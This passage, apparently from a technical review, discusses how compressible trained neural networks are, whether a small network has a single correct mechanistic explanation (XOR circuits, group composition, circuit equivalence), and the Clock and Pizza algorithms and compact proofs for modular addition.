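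The same formula shows why the best description can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has λ = 10, and another has λ = 100 but encodes each example in 0.01 fewer bits. For n examples, the second solution's complexity adds 90 log2 n bits, while its better fit saves 0.01n bits. The simpler solution therefore gives the shorter total description up to about 155,000 examples, and the more complex one does beyond that. Describing special cases can likewise become worthwhile as the data set grows.

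The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their probabilities exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness when the theory is applied to language. They suggest treating each long chunk of training text as one independent example, which is reasonable for early training but does not cover later fine-tuning.

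### Measurements on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ with rounding by comparing the volume of one cell in the grid of rounded values with the volume of good settings. The comparison suggests that each weight needs about (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits. In the example with 1,000 weights and a tolerance of one in a million, this is about one bit per weight when λ is 50 and about ten in an ordinary model. However, a cell with the right volume may still not fit inside the region of good settings. If one of two weights is irrelevant, the good settings form a long, thin strip. A grid with equal spacing in both directions must be as fine as the strip is narrow, so ordinary rounding uses bits on the irrelevant weight too.

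Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights without raising the error by more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately by sampling weight settings near the trained one and measuring how much worse these performed on average.

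Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Within the range of checkpoints the researchers selected for each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation. The fit was worse for other kinds of compression. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as λ rose, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to the size of each weight gave the expected trend, while adding equal noise to every weight gave a more complicated one. When they removed attention heads at random and retrained the models, the results were too irregular to compare with λ.

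The strong correlation for rounding is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and anything else that rises steadily would correlate with them too. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, but the researchers fitted the number itself. Their estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for networks of this size. A λ of 500 in the largest model would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight under the formula. The estimates may rank checkpoints correctly, but we can't yet use them to work out how small a network could become.

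Compressibility can also change for reasons unrelated to how much a network has learned. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the damage from rounding increases abruptly when engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, regardless of the amount of data. In one family of models, the damage grew more abruptly when the learning rate fell more steeply.

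### When a network replaces a table with a rule

Some small networks become simpler as they learn. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* reports experiments in which transformers of one or two layers learned arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to zero after 112. Each operation has about 12,800 possible questions, and the networks trained on 20 or 30 per cent of them. Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, which means they first memorise the training questions and then, much later, suddenly start answering the remaining ones correctly.

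To measure complexity, the researchers first removed detail that made no difference to performance. They approximated each weight matrix with a simpler one, rounded the numbers, and checked that the error changed by less than a set limit. Then they compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and searched for the combination of approximation and rounding that gave the smallest file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than the compressed raw weights.

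In networks trained with regularisation, the measured complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. The compressed size of the raw weights barely changed during training, so it would not have shown any of this. In some of the networks, rounding alone also failed to show the rise and fall.

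This comes close to directly measuring a network's move from many descriptions to one. A memorised table is a collection of local summaries, each for one training question, while the rule of arithmetic covers every question. The rule for addition fits on one line, but the compressed networks were still much larger than that, and all were too large for their size to guarantee good answers to new questions.

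Limited capacity may also push networks towards general rules. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which contain nothing to generalise from, and found that models like GPT could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. At 3.6 bits per weight, the small chatbot nanochat could store about two billion bits, or 1 per cent of its training text, so it can't be a table of that text.

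Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per weight in another family of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per weight for factual knowledge. If a network stores two bits of arbitrary facts per weight, no method can compress it below two bits per weight without losing some of those facts.

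The estimated λ shows no overall fall in the Pythia models like the one in the arithmetic networks. In all but the smallest, it rises smoothly throughout the training period studied. This doesn't rule out grokking on a smaller scale. A language model might replace special cases with a rule in one area while learning new material in many others, and λ for the whole network would still rise.

### Codes that learn as they go

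A sender can also transmit a network without sending its weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers two people who have the same images, only one of whom knows the labels. The sender encodes the first few labels directly, and both people train identical networks on them. They use these networks to predict the next batch, so a label that the network gives probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to send. That is one bit at a probability of one half and about 0.015 bits at 99 per cent. Both then retrain on everything sent so far before the next batch. Once the receiver has all the labels, training on them produces the final weights.

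This method, known as prequential coding, did far better than sending the weights. For two standard sets of images with ten classes each, the total costs were:

| Method | 60,000 handwritten digits | 50,000 small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, with no network | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Weights at 32 bits each | more than 8.6 million bits | more than 428 million bits |
| Compressed weights | more than 400,000 bits | more than 14 million bits |
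| Learning as one goes | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

Sending even the compressed weights took more bits than sending the labels without a network. The last row showed that the networks had still found a short description of the data despite their many weights, though the earlier rows alone would have suggested otherwise.

Blier and Ollivier suggested that the information in the final weights is the total code length minus the bits needed to encode the labels if the receiver already had the trained network. For example, if the final network could encode the digit labels in 100 bits, the weights would account for the other 4,000. Yang, Shi and colleagues made this more rigorous in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), proving that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, this difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights,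 given a receiver who has the inputs and the training procedure.

Prequential coding works less well for text, because even an excellent model can't predict every word. Qiu and colleagues applied it to language models with 100 million weights, trained on two billion tokens. The code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, because most of it recorded which words came next. They instead used requential coding, the teacher-and-student method that Finzi and colleagues also use. It leaves out most of that information and compressed the student to below four bits per weight, or close to one bit for models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data.

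Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same error, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. An average of several networks also needed fewer bits than a single network with the same error. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how complex a network's learned content is, although Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the saving to the extra computation larger models use in decoding.

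Requential coding accumulates messages throughout training, so the length it measures can only grow, even if the network later forgets what it learned. It therefore would not show the fall in complexity that occurred when the arithmetic networks generalised.

### Why a compressed file is not an explanation

*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online post, credits a user called jake_mendel with the objection that if understanding a network means compressing it, then a ZIP file of its weights should count as understanding. One reader replied that ZIP probably shrinks weights for "kinda boring reasons", namely the inefficient number format, and proposed comparing trained weights with random numbers. Zhu and colleagues' figures effectively make this comparison for the weights' exponents, and they support the reply.

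The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the arithmetic networks and the requential codes are compressible for more interesting reasons, and their compressed files are just as unreadable. The post proposes a further requirement, local decodability, which means that a reader can answer a question about one part of the network by examining a small part of the code, without unpacking the whole. People who understand a system can usually do this.

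In coding theory, a locally decodable code also has to work when some of its bits are damaged. If the reader may look at only two positions, this requirement makes the code's length grow exponentially with the length of the message. An explanation doesn't have to survive damage, so it need not be lengthened in this way. One could cut a file of weights into blocks and compress each separately, which would make the compressed file somewhat larger, but unpacking a block would give the reader only that block's weights.

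It therefore matters which parts someone can look up in the code. Another reader of the post asks why these should be parts of the original file. A third reader gives the example of a matrix with the rows (0.587785, −0.809017) and (0.809017, 0.587785). Its four numbers look arbitrary, and a program that compresses them as text saves perhaps half the space. But the matrix rotates the plane by 54 degrees (the reader mistakenly gives 36), and this angle is shorter and more useful than any of the four entries.

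By this standard, some of the shortest codes are the hardest to consult. To recover a single weight from a requential code, a reader has to replay the student's whole training. A sparse autoencoder gives a much longer description once its dictionary is counted, but a reader can reconstruct the activations for a token from a small number of its entries. A code like this is a single global description, but people use only a small part of it at a time, so it can replace many summaries.

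A file's size does not show whether its contents divide up this way. An ideal compressor would shrink the earlier function with eight domains to 650 bits, but nobody could tell from that number alone whether the function had one rule or eight. The ambiguity is much greater in a language model. At one bit per weight, a model of nanochat's size would take up 561 million bits, which is too little to store its training text but enough for 2.8 million unrelated rules of 200 bits each.

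A large file doesn't prove that a network lacks a short description. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin: for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which no one can prove a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string. So although almost every setting of the weights in Mingard and colleagues' small networks is nearly incompressible, nobody could prove this for a particular setting.

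## Whether a small network has only one correct explanation

A network's compressed size does not determine how many explanations fit it equally well. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence and the stated criteria rule out every alternative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computations contain only one explanation. For very small networks, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many meet the field's usual criteria.

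### The case for a single explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanation the "ur-explanation" and define it in terms of the representations the network learned in training. They judge how faithful a researcher's explanation is by how closely its intermediate values match the network's activations in each layer.

They defend the idea with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about science. Successful theories predict things nobody had observed when scientists proposed the theories. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so it is more reasonable to conclude that they are roughly true and that the things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

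Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. They first treat the trained network as the theory. The network condenses its training data and predicts new cases, which would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then treat the researcher's explanation as the theory and the network as the world. If the explanation predicts the activations in every layer, and those activations are representations, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

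The second condition uses a definition of representation from Jacqueline Harding's work. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and copying the pattern from one input to another can make the network mistake the second input for the first.

From this they conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument shows at most that a successful explanation is probably close to the truth. Uniqueness also requires that no two explanations could predict every layer equally well while dividing the computation into different steps. The complete record of every multiplication and addition for a given input is certainly a unique explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is too long to be illuminating.

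### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique in networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A four-bit table describes its outputs completely, so the only open question is how the network computes them. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "at least one input is true, and not both".

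An explanation here specifies which logic gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. In one of two approaches, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues did this by running every possible part of the network on its own and keeping the parts that gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron so that its activations were consistent with the gate's output on every input.

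Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. To test for a match, they run the network on one input, record a neuron's activation, and write it into the same neuron while the network processes another input. They also make the corresponding change in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output for all 16 pairs of inputs and for every intermediate step of the algorithm.

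Neither approach gave a single answer.

| Approach | What could vary | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 circuits gave all the right answers |
| Circuit first | The interpretation of a circuit | 536 per circuit on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested matched perfectly |
| Algorithm first | Its location in the network | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms |

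The circuits and their interpretations give 45,543 explanations, and the placements add 159. Each explanation covers all four possible inputs, so they are competing global descriptions. This is evidence against there being only one correct explanation, but it is not evidence that the network can only be described by local summaries.

### One circuit with 24 interpretations

Méloux and colleagues list all the interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which shows how they differ. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer and one output. The activation of one first-layer neuron is above 0.321 when both inputs are off, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one is on, and below −0.003 when both are on. A logic gate has only two outputs, so the interpreter has to choose a threshold. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321.

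The other first-layer neuron also has three levels in the same order. In one interpretation, the original neuron means "not both" and the other means "neither". A second-layer neuron is off when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, which happens when exactly one input is on, and it is on otherwise. The output reverses this neuron, so it is on when exactly one input is on, as XOR requires. Another interpretation swaps the meanings of the two first-layer neurons and works just as well.

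Many of the 24 interpretations differ much less than this. Two of them, for example, differ only in whether a second-layer neuron computes "the first neuron is off" or "both first-layer neurons are off". These gates give different outputs only when the first neuron ("not both") is off and the second ("neither") is on, which is impossible because both inputs would have to be on and off at once. If we count gates as the same when they give the same output for every combination of inputs they actually receive, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

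Those six interpretations come from two ways of setting the first layer's thresholds and three ways of setting the second's. All six simplify one description, in which each hidden neuron has three levels that depend on how many inputs are on. That description predicts the activations more closely than any of the six, so it is more faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure. There are several interpretations because the description language allows only two-valued gates, much as a language that can only list cases cannot express the pattern in parity. But the three-level description merges the interpretations of only one circuit, and the network has 58 others.

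The number of explanations depends on the network's size and training. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Longer training reduced them only modestly, and even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

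### The dispute over group composition

Two teams have also published incompatible explanations of the same kind of network with one hidden layer, reporting different algorithms for the same task. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and output the single permutation that has the same effect. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible questions.

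Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave the earlier account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer.

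In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that neurons test simple facts about the answer, such as whether it sends item 5 to place 1.

In the example, the first permutation sends item 5 to place j, and the second sends whatever is in place k to place 1. The first adds 2j − 6 to the neuron's input and the second adds 6 − 2k, so the total is 2(j − k). This is zero exactly when j equals k, which is when item 5 ends up in place 1. The non-linear step turns negative totals into zero, so this neuron also outputs zero when j is less than k. A second neuron with the opposite signs gives a positive output in those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of item and place,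 identify the answer.

Sets of permutations that agree on a fact like this are called cosets. Stander and colleagues removed the neurons whose values did not follow cosets from 128 networks, and 126 of them kept their accuracy. They also replaced the non-linear step with the absolute value, which should make each test cleaner if their account is right. Accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell. They knew of no reason why the matrix account would predict this.

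Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrices in the network shuffle a small set of vectors. In the most common case, each permutation of the items rearranges five vectors that are evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of vectors, so covering every pair takes at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

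This structure implies that each neuron's values come from one matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and that they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. It also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of these permutations much more often than the other, which had puzzled researchers. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the rare one would need 100 neurons.

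To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer. It then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. An incorrect explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the real weights.

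The idealised network built from the vector account is so symmetrical that running it on one question is enough to determine its answers to all 14,400. On 100 trained networks, the program based on this account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the real network on every question. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. With the coset account, the guaranteed accuracy was zero for every network.

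A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because there is no fixed way to turn an informal account into a proof, and Wu and colleagues may have chosen one that was too pessimistic. They also give a reason to discount the earlier experiments. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

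The dispute ended with an account that combined the correct parts of both earlier ones. This gives some support to the idea that a network has one explanation, but it does not show that the explanation is unique, because a different one might come with an equally good guarantee that it captures the network well. Wu and colleagues also claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons did not fit together as the account requires, although all the networks had learned the same task from the same kind of training.

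### Stricter tests and reworded explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could rule out some of the competing explanations. They doubt that simplicity would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They look instead to the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out.

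Interventions could help narrow down the 24 interpretations of the circuit. Two gates that differ only on a combination of inputs that never normally occurs will both fit all the ordinary activations. But an experimenter can create that combination by overwriting one neuron. The two gates then imply different values in the next layer, so the experiment could eliminate one interpretation.

Interventions can also mislead researchers about what a part of a network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare them with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption came partly from effects on other regions. Later parts of a language model can similarly compensate when researchers ablate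 an attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a part performs, then choosing interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

Studies of language models have found the same algorithm at different model sizes and stages of training, even when different parts carried it out. This suggests that a network might have only one correct explanation of which algorithm it uses, but several of where that algorithm is located. Méloux and colleagues count two placements of one algorithm as incompatible explanations, but someone who wants to know only which algorithm the network uses would count them as one.

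Some of their algorithms may also be the same algorithm in different words. In the network with the 24-interpretation circuit, two of the four formulas that matched were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". These are equivalent by elementary logic, and they use the same neurons with "on" and "off" exchanged. Méloux and colleagues mention a less trivial example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics. These start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so no experiment could determine whether they are two theories or one.

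In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition leads to a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what that interpretation is.

The test makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own altered copy or the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can nearly turn one into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, each result should be about equally common. In n rounds with two comparisons each, let s be the number of times the altered copy is at least as close as the other network. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, which is 1 if s is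 half the total number of comparisons and 0 if s is all of them.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two procedures are.

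Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A model with 160 million weights matched one with 2.8 billion, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn how the large one does the task. But making the altered copies required knowing which parts of each model belonged to the circuit.

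If two networks score 1 on this test, whatever explains one should explain the other, but there may still be several possible explanations, and the test doesn't show which is correct. Sun and Toneva also show that the answer depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. An interpretation that specifies every weight fits only one network, while one that describes only the outputs fits every network with the same outputs. They conclude that interpretations can't be unique until someone fixes the level of detail.

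### Larger networks

In the small networks, the number of explanations rose with network size and fell as the networks learned more functions. A language model is both far larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't directly infer from the enumeration results what to expect of one. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Each of these circuits can be combined with all of the earlier layers, so the complete network has at least as many.

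In large models, researchers can test only some of the candidate explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines language models from three families as they answer ordinary questions. For each answer, it takes the group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible and tests all its subsets. It was common for more than one subset to be enough to produce the answer when the model's confidence was low, and less common when its confidence was high.

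Some of this variety may come from real duplication inside the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that language models contain backup parts and run several pathways at once. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, several circuits produce the same answer at the same time, so an explanation that describes only one of them is correct but incomplete.

Researchers still disagree about whether different circuits perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs within a task and found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* itself compared circuits produced by different reasonable choices of method, and those circuits were not interchangeable when tested. So a researcher who finds two circuits can't assume that they are two forms of the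 same explanation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits preserve a model's performance on a task but share few connections. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share ten have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5 per cent. The paper also argues that a circuit which preserves performance on a whole family of prompts must preserve it, to the same tolerance, on any part of that family. This doesn't follow if performance means average accuracy. A circuit that loses 2 percentage points overall could pass as a global explanation yet get every prompt wrong in a domain that makes up 2 per cent of the family.

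## One algorithm or many special-case rules in networks that do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a network learns one rule or many, because researchers can list every question and already know the answers. Small networks trained only on modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic used in the grokking experiments, often learn one method that covers every question, but language models doing ordinary arithmetic appear to combine thousands of narrow rules. Later work suggests that these findings conflict less than they first seemed to.

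### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained the network for 40,000 passes over 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered all its training questions correctly but became nearly perfect on the others only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

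The network turns each number a into an angle, which at frequency k is 360° × ka/113 with full turns removed. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 50 is 70.1° and the angle for 80 is 328.1°. They add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after removing a full turn, which is also the angle for 17.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and it combines them using two trigonometric identities:

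cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 70.1° and 328.1°, the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The second product is added because the sine of 328.1° is negative. The last layer then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle and c's angle.

The right answer, 17, scores 1 at every frequency. At frequency 14, the number 25 is 3.2° away from it and scores 0.998, so a single frequency can barely separate the two. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the number 25 is 172° away and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the total is 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

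A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the error rose significantly. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Of the 512 neurons in the non-linear layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

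This description is global and short. Someone who knows the general method needs only about 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 possible frequencies this network uses, plus a few more for their strengths. The network's roughly 227,000 weights take up 7 million bits. The short description could not reproduce those weights, because it leaves out how each neuron contributes.

The same analysis showed how the method developed. The network memorised its training questions in the first 1,400 passes. It then built up the angle method until about pass 9,400, while its answers hardly changed visibly. Its error on new questions dropped after that, as it lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, seems to have driven the change, since these networks also never generalised without regularisation.

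The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on much less data. A two-part code involves a similar trade-off between listing the answers and stating the rule. Listing the answers to Nanda and colleagues' roughly 3,831 training questions takes about 26,000 bits, and each further question adds almost seven bits, while the rule stays the same length.

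*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on the task doesn't always settle on one frequency.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that a small change to the network could produce a different method, which they called the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When the researchers held attention constant, so that the heads copied equally from every token, the network used the Pizza instead.

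The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 3 + 5 = 8, and the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The sum 10 + 10 is also 8, and the midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the usual non-linear step.

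The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness shows up in the formulas for the score of an answer c, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on networks that added modulo 59. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are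 usually not opposite at another. Even this network therefore relies on several imperfect rules, which have the same form but usually fail on different pairs of numbers.

As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. Many networks used neither method. By the paper's strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers did not work out what the others were doing.

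*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are all versions of one algorithm. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

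Each neuron in the first layer is active for a group of possible answers whose angles are close together at the neuron's frequency. When the frequency divides the modulus, these groups can be exact remainder groups. Otherwise they are approximate, but several frequencies together still single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With modulus 113, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times larger.

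They checked this account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. They could not explain why some one-layer networks learn every possible frequency, while similar networks with another layer or a learned representation of the inputs learn only a handful. In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits by studying all the neurons for a given representation together. They concluded that the Clock and Pizza designs implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations.

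Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, as Sun and Toneva found for interpretations in general. Both designs place numbers on several circles and choose the answer on which the circles agree. At that level of detail, one description covers both. But predicting what happened when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle requires more detail, because the Pizza network then failed on pairs a certain distance apart and the Clock network did not.

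### Proof length as a test of an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the kind of proof that Wu and colleagues used to compare accounts of group composition in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They judge an explanation by the accuracy it can guarantee and by the length of the proof, which is roughly the computation needed to calculate that guarantee from the weights. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should shorten the proof without weakening the guarantee much, or strengthen the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

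Their test case was finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which has about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers with one attention head and no separate non-linear layer. The explanation is simple: the head pays each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them, averaged over the 151 networks, show the range:

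| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into its main paths and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining two limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

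The first use of the explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows use the same explanation and about the same amount of computation, so the gap between them comes only from how they were written.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. One pattern in the table of attention scores, the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than the next. What remains looks like noise and has little effect in practice. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a short proof has to approximate each matrix separately instead of multiplying them out. It must then assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10,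 but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network can have a short description that is accurate on average, but no short proof of that accuracy. Proof length therefore differs from description length in bits, because a proof must also show that everything the description omits is harmless.

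*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to fill a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Earlier researchers knew the non-linear layer's inputs and outputs, but they had checked the connection between them by running the layer on every question, which gives no compression. Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, which use the Pizza algorithm. They noticed that each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle φ, that its effect on the output is shifted by 2φ, and that the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

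Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With the frequency k measured in units of 2π/59, the exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. A proof no longer has to run the layer on every pair of numbers, because it only has to limit the gap between the rectangles and the curve.

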